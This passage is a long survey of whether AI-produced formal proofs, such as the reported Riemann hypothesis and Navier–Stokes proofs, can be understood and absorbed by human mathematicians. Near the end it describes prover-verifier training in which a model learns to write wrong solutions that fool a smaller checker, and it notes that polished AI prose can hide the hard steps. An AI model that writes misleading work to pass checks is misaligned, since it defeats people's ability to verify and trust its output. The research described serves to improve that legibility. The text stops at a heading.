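Four days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, two philosophers argued that the company had given an answer but not yet a solution. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish between two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they know and use to make progress. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

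1. To solve a mathematical problem, someone has to provide a proof that is both logical and intelligible.
2. A formal proof can be logical without being intelligible.
3. In the past, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that make the theorem true. AI systems can now do so.
4. An AI system can therefore answer a mathematical question without solving the problem.

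They compare such an answer to the "42" that a computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* when asked about the meaning of life. They acknowledge that OpenAI gave much more than a "yes" by publishing a manuscript as well as Lean code. But they complained that it was not yet clear whether mathematicians could learn from these what they expect to learn from a proof.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about what counts as a solution. To support it, De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says that proof matters for the Navier–Stokes problem because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The quotation is good evidence of what the Institute hoped for when it offered the prize. But a mathematician who only needs to know whether a lemma is true may be satisfied with an answer alone, so the premise is more plausible for famous problems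 than for routine ones.

The premise also depends on how much understanding "intelligible" requires. If a proof has to show why the theorem is true, many accepted proofs fail. A computer search established that a standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, but Tanswell and Berg note that nothing in the search explains why the number is 17. They add that many traditional proofs may not be explanatory either. If people only need to be able to follow each step, EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture already qualifies. De Toffoli and Duede seem to require something in between, namely ideas that experts can share and reuse.

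Few people dispute that a formal proof can be unintelligible, but philosophers disagree about what makes an ordinary written proof good. On what they call the standard view, a written proof is correct if, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson reply that logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already accepted, so the possibility of formalising a proof is not what makes it valuable. But Avigad, a leading defender of the standard view, also thinks that mathematicians ultimately want understanding, so one can accept that view without thinking that a formal proof is all mathematicians need.

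The historical premise is roughly right, although the four-colour and Robbins proofs are partial exceptions. A more serious difficulty is that a proof's intelligibility can change. Kauffman made EQP's proof intelligible without changing what it proved, so on De Toffoli and Duede's definition, an answer would have become a solution several years after the computer found it. That is reasonable, but it means their verdict on a proof that is only days or weeks old has to be provisional.

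Another objection is that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have not read. Thurston recalls learning as a graduate student that he could quote any result that people in the field generally accepted, and that he did not have to read everything in his bibliography. If a mathematician can rely on a colleague's proof without reading it, it is not obvious why relying on a machine's unread proof should be worse.

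De Toffoli and Duede respond to this point in a later essay about the Riemann hypothesis, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They accept that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own specialities, but argue that a proof is special because in principle anyone can check it without trusting anybody. This reply is weaker than it looks, because in practice nobody can check the whole classification of finite simple groups, while anyone with a large enough computer can run a kernel on a formal proof. That person has to trust the hardware and software, but not another mathematician's word.

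Thurston's experience suggests a better reply to the objection. When he doubted a result, he could ask people, and they would explain it or send him to someone who could. A mathematician who cites a theorem without reading its proof can usually count on somebody understanding it, but when a machine produces an unintelligible proof, there may be nobody to ask. The objection therefore shows that not every user of a theorem has to understand its proof, but it doesn't show that nobody has to. An AI system that could answer questions about its own proof might take the place of a human expert, and on Avigad's definition it might even count as understanding the proof. It would satisfy Thurston only if its answers led people to understand the proof.

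The Riemann proof fits De Toffoli and Duede's argument less easily than their title suggests. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the proof, but Alpöge has publicly described several of the ideas behind it, including the chain of theta lifts. Other mathematicians may be able to use those ideas before anyone can survey the proof.

De Toffoli and Duede also respond to the claim that AI has "solved" mathematics, as computers are said to have solved chess and Go. They argue that even if AI systems gave intelligible solutions to every open problem, mathematicians would still develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach. In their view, mathematics was never a game with a final score, so mathematicians don't need to fall back on enjoyment as their reason to carry on, as chess players did and as some people advise.

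### Tao's rule

Tao reaches a similar conclusion by asking what mathematicians want from solving problems. If the goal is only to solve as many as possible, people will produce plenty of wrong solutions, so the goal has to include verifying them. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, so the goal also has to include communicating proofs clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the proof, which means explaining, simplifying and absorbing it until they can use its ideas. In the last and slowest stage, they work the result into the standard theory of the field and teach it to students.

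Tao argues that, in the past, progress towards one of these goals usually brought progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other people then learned and applied. Mathematicians could therefore reward solutions and expect progress towards the other goals to follow. AI systems can produce solutions without that progress, so rewarding solutions no longer encourages everything that mathematicians care about.

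Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with correct attribution. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

This rule concerns what mathematicians should publish and does not cast doubt on a kernel's check of a proof. It is also weaker than a requirement that proofs be surveyable. Appel and Haken would probably have satisfied it, because they could explain their strategy without having checked every pattern by hand. It is less clear whether McCune would have satisfied it with the Robbins proof. He could explain how EQP searched and why Winker's condition was enough, but perhaps not why EQP's particular steps led to the result.

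The rule need not hide unexplained proofs from the people best able to explain them, because anyone can post a Lean file online without publishing it in a journal. Calling such a proof incomplete also makes it clear that work remains, and gives some credit to whoever does it.

### Truth first, understanding later

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University who lists his computer as a co-author, has long argued that the aim of mathematics is to find out what is true. On this view, the limits of human comprehension are a temporary obstacle, and it would be a mistake to restrict mathematics to what people can follow.

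Yu and Jia describe a related position they call accelerationist. Its supporters argue that technology has often come before understanding. Newton's calculus preceded its rigorous foundations by more than a century, and computer simulations of fluids came decades before a formal theory of turbulence. The supporters also argue that, given enough formal theorems, new abstractions and intuitions may emerge.

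Calculus is a poor precedent for accepting unintelligible proofs. Newton's successors could understand its ideas, teach them and apply them to planets and pendulums, even though they lacked a rigorous justification. A formal proof that nobody understands provides that justification but gives people no ideas to use. The Robbins conjecture is a better example for the accelerationists, because a computer proved it first and people worked out how to understand the proof afterwards.

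Anyone who thinks truth is the only aim of mathematics should be satisfied with Rav's oracle. Someone who would still want to know why its answers were correct shares Thurston's goal, and disagrees with him only about whether a result must be understood before it counts as progress.

As a compromise, Yu and Jia propose that every proof should have at least one shorter version that its readers have the time and ability to check, and that stays close enough to the original in meaning. A reader might check the main line of an argument, for example, and leave billions of small steps to a machine. But there is no agreed way to measure how much meaning a summary loses, and Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have no adequate summary. If so, people would be able to understand only part of mathematics.

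## The case that machine proofs will outrun human understanding

Within a day of the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, and another group of mathematicians objected that nobody understood it. According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human could reasonably claim to understand the Lean code or to be responsible for it. Alpöge said that the argument draws on "an astounding amount of mathematics" that he was still working to absorb, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

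Several mathematicians worry that this will become normal. Put together, their worries make the following argument:

1. Training that rewards an AI system only for passing a check does not reward it for writing readably.
2. The resulting proofs are long and contain few concepts that people can reuse.
3. AI systems produce proofs faster than people can absorb them.
4. Some true statements have no short proof, so no amount of rewriting would put their proofs within human reach.
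5. Important results that nobody understands will therefore pile up, and people will never understand some of them.

Better training could make machine proofs more clearly written, and more readers could reduce the backlog of proofs waiting to be read, but neither would help with a theorem whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to read.

### Training that rewards only a passed check

Lean's kernel accepts a tangled proof as readily as a clear one. If training rewards only proofs that the kernel accepts, nothing in it favours clarity. The Riemann release looks like the product of such training. Only one of its 175,187 files contained comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

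But developers can reward other qualities. AlphaProof lost a point for every tactic, which favoured short proofs. Aryal mentions a model that was trained to simplify proofs and more than halved their length on contest problems. A short proof can still be hard to learn from, because a single tactic can replace the reasoning that a reader wanted to see.

A company could instead train a model on ratings of how clearly it writes. Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably, but warns that it could become too polished. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. When a person writes a proof, the difficult parts are usually marked by something like an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows the reader where to slow down. A system trained to write smoothly may remove these signs, making the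 hardest step look as easy as the routine ones.

Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out. But Tao is an exceptional reader, and others may have given up.

The premise is therefore true when a model is trained solely on whether the kernel accepts its proofs, but companies choose what to reward and what to ask for. The later history of the Riemann proof shows how much those choices can matter.

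### The length of the Riemann and Fermat proofs

Alpöge's announcement said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. Three days later he called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had gone for length because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". The post was full of jokes, so it is hard to know how much of the length was deliberate.

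Landymore contrasts the 60,000 pages with a human-written proof of under 1,000 pages released at the same time. The comparison is weak because readers using AI models found problems in the human draft within hours, according to Torres.

Most of the Lean code turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new version written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems and comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact edition.

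Sernau's team restructured the proof and gave the readable edition extensive documentation and a navigation guide. Deleting unused code could not have achieved the same result. In an earlier project that Jay describes, volunteers tried to delete everything that the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Nobody has yet tested how much a number theorist can learn from the readable edition, but the original's length and lack of comments were clearly due in large part to haste.

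Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long as the original Riemann proof. Claude reportedly completed it in eleven days, and it reportedly has about fourteen million lines, slightly more than Buzzard's figure. The table shows how long it would take to read this and other Lean code at one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The rate is arbitrary, so the times are useful mainly for comparing the rows.

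| Lean code | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | 142 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, by Claude | 14 million | 117 years |
| Mathlib in October 2025 | 2 million | 17 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | 300,000 | 2½ years |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | 76,000 | 8 months |

Nobody would need to read all of a long formal proof, because much of it covers mathematics that experts already know. Buzzard's own project on Fermat's Last Theorem began by assuming what mathematicians knew by about the 1980s, but a complete Lean proof has to include everything it relies on that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard also told He that Claude had taken a somewhat different route through the literature than his team had, so the team still had work to do.

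The Riemann proof has a similar structure. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original seventeen million lines of code, and that the rest builds the tools it needs. Many of these tools belong to established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. A specialist in those theories could skip most of the code, but would still have more than a million lines to read.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has tried to write the argument out for human readers. He released a 164-page guide the day after Alpöge's announcement and a 265-page version a day later. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems and restricted it to the zeta function. In the guide, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two other estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces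 the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers can follow the outline of the argument, but have to rely on the Lean code for its central part.

The guide also helps estimate roughly how long a readable proof would be. If 15 million lines of code correspond to 60,000 pages, the compact edition's 76,000 lines correspond to about 300. Rubinstein's guide is already nearly that long and leaves out the hardest work, so a full account will probably be far longer. It could still be much shorter than the proof classifying the finite simple groups, which specialists have managed to share among themselves.

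### Measuring how well proofs are organised

Length alone does not show whether a proof contains few reusable ideas. Aryal tried to measure this more directly by comparing Mathlib with a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Mathlib's reviewers polish its proofs, so Aryal also included two less polished research projects written by people.

One of the measures concerns intermediate claims, which a proof establishes along the way. Stating a claim separately takes up space, and the space is repaid only if the proof uses the claim often enough. If the claim's own proof has size p and the rest of the argument uses it u times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter when

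(u − 1) × p > u + 1

A claim with a proof of size 10 that is used three times saves space, since 20 is greater than 4. A claim used only once never saves space, since the left-hand side is then 0. In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than they would be without them, compared with 26% in the human research projects and 13% in Mathlib.

Aryal also checked whether authors had missed chances to shorten their proofs. The method removes all the intermediate claims, finds every piece of reasoning that occurs more than once, and calculates how much shorter the proof would be if each such piece were proved once and reused. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of this possible compression, the human research projects 61%, and OpenAI's proofs 31%. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which produce repetitive steps that no author can turn into named claims. Among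 proofs that use no such tactics, the figures are 86%, 82% and 55%.

These results are good evidence that AI systems organise their proofs less economically than people do, but weaker evidence that the proofs are hard to understand. A claim used only once makes a proof longer, but it may help the reader by marking a stage in the argument, and most claims in Mathlib are used only once. The compression measure also counts only exact repetitions. Aryal points out that it cannot detect general statements that apply to many different cases, which is what a mathematician's lemmas usually are. It therefore misses much of what people mean by a reusable concept.

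Some apparent differences between human and AI proofs also depend on which human proofs are compared. The typical OpenAI theorem takes 27 steps to prove, compared with 18.5 for the typical Mathlib theorem and 29 for the typical theorem in the human research projects. Those projects also leave about as many assumptions unused as OpenAI's do. The comparison is rough because the human projects come from only two efforts, but it suggests that some of the untidiness is normal in unrevised research code.

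Human-written formal proofs can be enormous too, for uninteresting reasons. Mathlib contains a proof that a certain 8×8 matrix has determinant 1. The calculation is within human understanding, but with its intermediate claims removed, the proof has 561,653 parts because a tactic generates the same pieces of calculation repeatedly. Storing each repeated piece only once would leave 8,156 parts.

### Bessis's two libraries

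In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), the mathematician David Bessis predicted that formal mathematics would split in two. Mathlib would remain a readable library, and an unreadable one, which he called "Mathslop", would grow beside it. Mathslop would contain theorems known to be true through proofs that no human has understood.

Bessis had in mind a formalisation of work by Maryna Viazovska, who found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math, Inc. formalised her results with its AI system, Gauss, and produced about 200,000 lines of Lean. Bessis objected that the code had no intelligible interface and that no sensible person would merge it into Mathlib.

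An interface here means the definitions and theorems that people can use without reading the proofs behind them. Mathlib's reviewers insist on general statements and shared definitions, so anyone working with a concept can use the theorems others have proved about it. If a large project defines its own version of the concept for one purpose, those theorems don't apply to it until somebody proves that the two versions agree. A kernel will still accept the project's proofs, but the separate definition makes the project hard to build on.

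Aryal's figures support Bessis's complaint. The sphere-packing proofs achieved 14% of the possible compression, the lowest share of any collection, and their intermediate claims made half of them longer. The sample excluded a fifth of the theorems, which no longer compiled with the version of Lean that Aryal used.

Still, sphere packing is an imperfect example of what Bessis predicted, because Gauss's unreadable code translated a proof by Viazovska that mathematicians had already understood for years. The Riemann proof is a better example, since people had no other proof to read. It also suggests that a theorem need not stay in the unreadable library for long, although Mathlib's reviewers would have to approve each part of the new version before it could join the readable library.

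Bessis gives a reason to expect the readable library to survive. AI systems could not have formalised anything without Mathlib's clean definitions, so even a company that cares only about proving more theorems benefits from a well-organised library. But a company might organise its code in a way that suits its own models but doesn't help people.

### Where proofs pile up

AI has greatly sped up the first two of Tao's stages, generating proofs and verifying them with Lean. Explaining proofs, accepting them and incorporating them into standard theory still depend mostly on people. Tao therefore expects proofs to accumulate throughout this process, which he calls "proof indigestion".

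A backlog of proofs awaiting verification had already formed when Tao wrote in August 2026. A website that collects Paul Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated solutions, and for many of them no expert had volunteered to check the argument. Several of the people who submitted solutions said they were not qualified to check them. Formal proof can clear the verification backlog, but fewer than half of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof.

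A verified proof still needs an explanation. Tao finds that AI-written papers often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview that lets readers decide whether to continue. Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, but Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

Acceptance depends on volunteer referees, who get little credit. First Proof had 30 specialists for 39 solutions. At that ratio, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would occupy about 550 specialists. The specialists would also have to work out which manuscripts deserve the effort, because the results, according to He, are generally agreed to range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. Tao would let software screen out papers with missing references or incoherent writing, but does not think it can replace human referees.

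Incorporating a result into standard theory takes even longer. Mathematicians have to find its natural level of generality, replace its first proof with the right one and connect it to related results. Tao considers this stage the most valuable. He also thinks AI can speed it up least, because it requires broad agreement, and adds that many applications become possible only after it is finished.

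Tao describes the change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, so they reward whoever finds a proof first. The system was already under strain before AI because papers were multiplying and major proofs were growing longer and more specialised.

People can understand more mathematics even as the backlog grows. In the 1970s, mathematicians were already publishing far more theorems than anyone could absorb. Suppose people used to prove and understand thirty theorems in a field, and now AI systems prove a thousand, of which people understand fifty. People understand a smaller share of what is known, but more mathematics than before. The backlog supports the argument's conclusion only if it contains results that people badly want to understand, or if dealing with it takes up time they would have spent understanding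 something else.

The size of the backlog also depends on what mathematicians reward. Tao wants them to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganising. If universities and journals did this, more people would do that work. But they would read no faster, so a large enough supply of proofs would still exceed what people could absorb.

### Solutions that spoil a problem

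A proof that nobody understands may also discourage people from looking for one they would understand. Bessis describes this happening with one of his own theorems. He claimed the result and hoped that a bright young mathematician would write it up as part of a broader theory, but later decided that claiming it had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Thurston's theorems on foliations had a similar effect on a whole field.

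Tao applied the same worry to AI on 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, and that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how they do it. Much of the problem's value therefore lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. Until recently, he had thought AI might help both to solve the problem and to prepare the next advances in the field. He now saw a realistic chance that a solution generated mainly by AI would come in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further progress.

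Later events do not settle whether he was right. OpenAI's proof left the unforced version open, and Buckmaster and Alpöge went on to prove it, so the problem could evidently still motivate people. But they might have had much less reason to finish if OpenAI had settled the unforced version as well.

The Riemann proof did not discourage people from trying to explain it either. Jay reports that about a hundred volunteers worked on the original code, and Rubinstein began his guide immediately. But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, so anyone who explains its proof can expect a large audience. Few of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release are likely to attract that much effort. The danger Bessis describes is greatest for results of moderate importance, which a doctoral student might once have spent three years proving and would now get little credit for explaining.

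### Truths without short proofs

Mathematicians have proved only one premise of this argument, that some truths have no short proof. Undecidability and Gödel's speed-up theorem imply that even the shortest proofs of some theorems are enormous, but not that these include any theorems people care about.

It is also hard to tell whether a theorem is beyond human understanding. Someone who had seen only the beginning of a lemma-free proof of Friedman's theorem about exponential towers could easily have concluded that it was, when the proof lacked only a few good lemmas. The first Riemann proof could have misled readers in the same way, because nothing in its seventeen million lines showed that 76,000 would be enough.

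Lemmas rarely shorten existing proofs that much. Aryal found that an author's intermediate claims, used as well as possible, could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs in any collection studied, whether people or AI systems had written them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the collections contain only theorems whose proofs a person or program could find, and would therefore miss theorems with only gigantic proofs.

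The four-colour theorem is the best-known candidate for a theorem that people care about and that has no short proof. It still has no proof that people can check by hand, but a short one may exist, since people have examined only a tiny part of the possible proofs.

AI may make such cases more common. When people had to find every proof themselves, a theorem whose shortest proof ran to a million pages stayed open, and nobody knew that the proof was too long for them to find. An AI system that can write millions of lines in eleven days could prove it. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true but have no practical way to tell whether a proof short enough to read also existed.

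## The case that human understanding can catch up

People can keep studying a proof that nobody understood when it was released, and the proof won't change in the meantime. They can shorten and reorganise it, using a kernel to confirm after every change that the new version still proves the same theorem. AI systems can do much of this work, and it has to succeed only once, because later readers can start from the best explanation anyone has written. On this view, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof were an early draft that people could later make easier to understand.

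*Math after AI*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, adds a historical reason for optimism. General relativity and quantum mechanics rest on centuries of work by brilliant people, yet universities teach them to undergraduates. More powerful abstractions made this possible, and the post predicts that AI will compress its own findings in the same way. Readers might then skip some steps of a proof, just as nobody now checks a program's multiplication of large numbers by hand.

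This history shows that people can absorb very hard ideas, but not that they can do it quickly enough to keep up with AI. The cases from 2026 are most useful as evidence of how quickly people can do this and what resources it takes.

### Experts who rewrote machine proofs

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. A clever method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), researchers widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent, partly because so many people had tried.

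An internal Anthropic model found a way to lower both exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so its value is almost entirely theoretical.

The model found the proof, and the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved it considerably. The model had reinvented tools it could have cited, used algebraic language the argument did not need, and left out many earlier papers. Its method also relied on random choices. The researchers removed the unnecessary parts, eliminated the randomness, and extended the method to answer questions that are not known in advance. In their version, everything follows from one algorithm for multiplying two long, thin tables of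 numbers, which calculates a chosen set of entries in less time than writing down the whole product would take.

They were unusually well prepared for this. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced for years that a related conjecture was false, and had an approach to refuting it. A doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried the approach unsuccessfully on several examples in 2022 and 2023. The model made the same approach work. Vassilevska Williams later reported that two short prompts to a public Claude model would have been enough, given Akmal's notes and two published papers. The case is good evidence that experts can understand a machine proof when they already know its main idea, but weaker evidence that they can understand proofs built on unfamiliar ideas.

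Later that month, AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is a fixed positive number. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that by 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible bound. It recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument.

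*Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. For example, B₁₂ is −691/2730, so the prime 691 divides its numerator. The theorem states that almost every prime p divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, B₆ and so on, up to an index of √p/(log p)ᵅ, for any fixed α greater than 1/2. Axiom's system, AxiomProver, received the statement in ordinary language and produced about 3,500 lines of Lean code without help. Number theorists at the company started from that code alone.

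Chen and colleagues then wrote a paper for human readers, without using AI. More than 1,000 of the lines prove a consequence of a classical theorem, which the paper simply cites. The rest of the argument comes down to counting:

- Let m be √X/(log X)ᵅ, and multiply together the numerators of B₂, B₄ and so on up to B₂ₘ. Apart from a few small primes, every prime up to X that breaks the rule divides this product.
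- The logarithm of the product is at most about m² log m, and a number of that size has at most about m² different prime factors.
- So at most about m² = X/(log X)²ᵅ primes up to X break the rule. There are about X/log X primes up to X, and 2α is greater than 1, so the exceptions become a vanishing share of them.

A reader can remember this argument and reuse it. Chen and colleagues write that turning the Lean file into the paper was "not a matter of reformatting", because they had to reconstruct the ideas and decide which details to leave out. They work for the company that built the system and describe the methods as standard for experts, so this was a fairly easy case.

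Even a short proof can take a lot of work to understand. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist who writes the blog AI Fails describes an open problem they posed in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it in a single run of nearly an hour when O'Donnell prompted it. The proof was about seven pages long and looked well written, but the blogger could not see the intuition behind it or keep all the notation in mind. It seemed easier to prove the result again from scratch, and the blogger's new proof takes two pages and establishes something slightly stronger. Knowing the answer in advance helped, but the work still put the blogger behind on other commitments.

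Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu show that people can also write up a major AI-assisted result themselves. They proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, even when no outside force acts on it. They used AI heavily and produced both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. On 20 November Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them, and he put this one first. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof came second, because its strategy was clear but the paper still needed proper writing, and the Riemann proof came last. Alpöge worked on all three, so the order may partly reflect how much time he and his co-authors had spent explaining each result.

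### The Riemann proof after two weeks

Rubinstein's guide and the shorter Lean versions were only part of the effort to explain the Riemann proof. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki built an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, which divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. It summarises the proof in three steps:

1. Chains of theta lifts and other tools give an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes. The limit is x raised to a power only slightly above 1/2, and it holds throughout certain long ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
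2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would be incompatible with that limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero to the right of the line with one to its left, so all the nontrivial zeros must be on the line.

The atlas describes the last two steps as well understood. All the difficulty is in the first step, where Rubinstein's guide relies on unproved hypotheses. But the guide works through the simplest case in full, so readers have at least one example to study.

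*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists further efforts up to 30 November. Rubinstein added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

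How far people had come depends on what one means by understanding. They could survey the outline within days, but Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Axiom reused the ideas within ten days, extending the method to families of larger number systems while assuming three published theorems. This shows that the method applies elsewhere, but because Axiom develops AI provers, the extension is little evidence of whether people could have done the same unaided.

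A rival proof shows how much it helps to know that a proof is correct before studying it. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft, released on the same day as Alpöge's proof, into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Readers who get stuck on a step in Alpöge's proof only have to find out why it is right, without wondering, as Masullo's readers had to, whether it is wrong.

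### What players learned from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

Chess and Go players have had longer than mathematicians to learn from superhuman AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach concepts from AlphaZero to four leading grandmasters. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the line of play selected by its search from worse lines. They kept only the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did.

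Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that illustrated these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the final set. They could not have succeeded by memorising moves, because the positions were new. But four players is a small sample, and practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

The evidence from Go covers many more people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became better.

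Some of that improvement may be imitation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 professional moves and found the largest gains early in the game, where players can most easily memorise a program's recommendations. A player who copies a strong opening has learned something useful, but may not know why it is strong.

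Go players can also try a different move and immediately see how the program's evaluation changes. It is harder to see what happens when part of a theorem is changed, although AI provers could answer some questions of this kind, as Rav's oracle would. But the professionals who improved after 2016 still lose to the programs, so people can learn a great deal from AI without catching up with it.

### Ways to make a machine proof readable

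In programming, "refactoring" means reorganising code without changing what it does. Someone refactoring a formal proof might turn repeated reasoning into a lemma, or replace a special-purpose definition with Mathlib's. A kernel then checks the result, so even an unreliable model can safely attempt large changes. The shortest version is not necessarily the clearest, which is presumably why Sernau's team also made a longer, readable edition of the Riemann proof.

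A model can also improve each proof while missing a problem that they all share. In a debate on the Lean community's forum, recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025), Joseph Myers imagined an AI system that writes a thousand proofs from awkward definitions. It might polish each one without flagging that the same inconvenience keeps recurring, whereas a person would take the repetition as a sign that the definitions should change.

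Another method is to extract an outline. Lean keeps track of which theorems each proof uses, so a program can draw a map of the dependencies, and a person or a model can pick out the few statements that matter most. The Riemann atlas also tests part of its outline. At two points in the argument, it replaces everything earlier with an assumption and has a kernel confirm that the conclusion follows. Readers can be sure that those parts fit together as described, even if they don't yet understand the parts.

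Records of an AI system's search for a proof could supply some of the missing insight. In the same forum debate, Tao argued that people learn from failed attempts to find a proof, and that they don't get this benefit from a machine's finished proof. Eric Vergo replied that an AI system can save every attempt and error message, whereas people forget things and erase chalkboards. Tao said this matched his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly revises programs. He had found its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than its final results. Timothy Chow objected that recording every misstep could make a proof much harder to follow. Someone would have to select the instructive failures, and outsiders can do that only if the company running the system releases the record.

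Developers can also train models to write more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model on school mathematics problems together with a smaller model that judged its solutions. The large model sometimes had to write a correct solution that the small model would accept, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. The small model learned from both. As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the solutions that were meant to be correct more accurately.

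In the same experiment, training for clarity as well as correctness produced only about half the gain in accuracy that training for correctness alone did. But training for correctness alone made the solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. School problems are very different from research mathematics, so these figures don't predict the trade-off for a long proof.

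Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar idea to harder mathematics in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to grade written proofs, then used its grades to train a prover. A proof earned full marks only if it was complete and justified every step clearly, and the prover also earned credit for identifying faults in its own work. This encourages proofs that a reader can check, but a proof can justify every step and still leave its main idea unclear, as the algebraic proof about sums of two squares does.

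### Misleading explanations and missing readers

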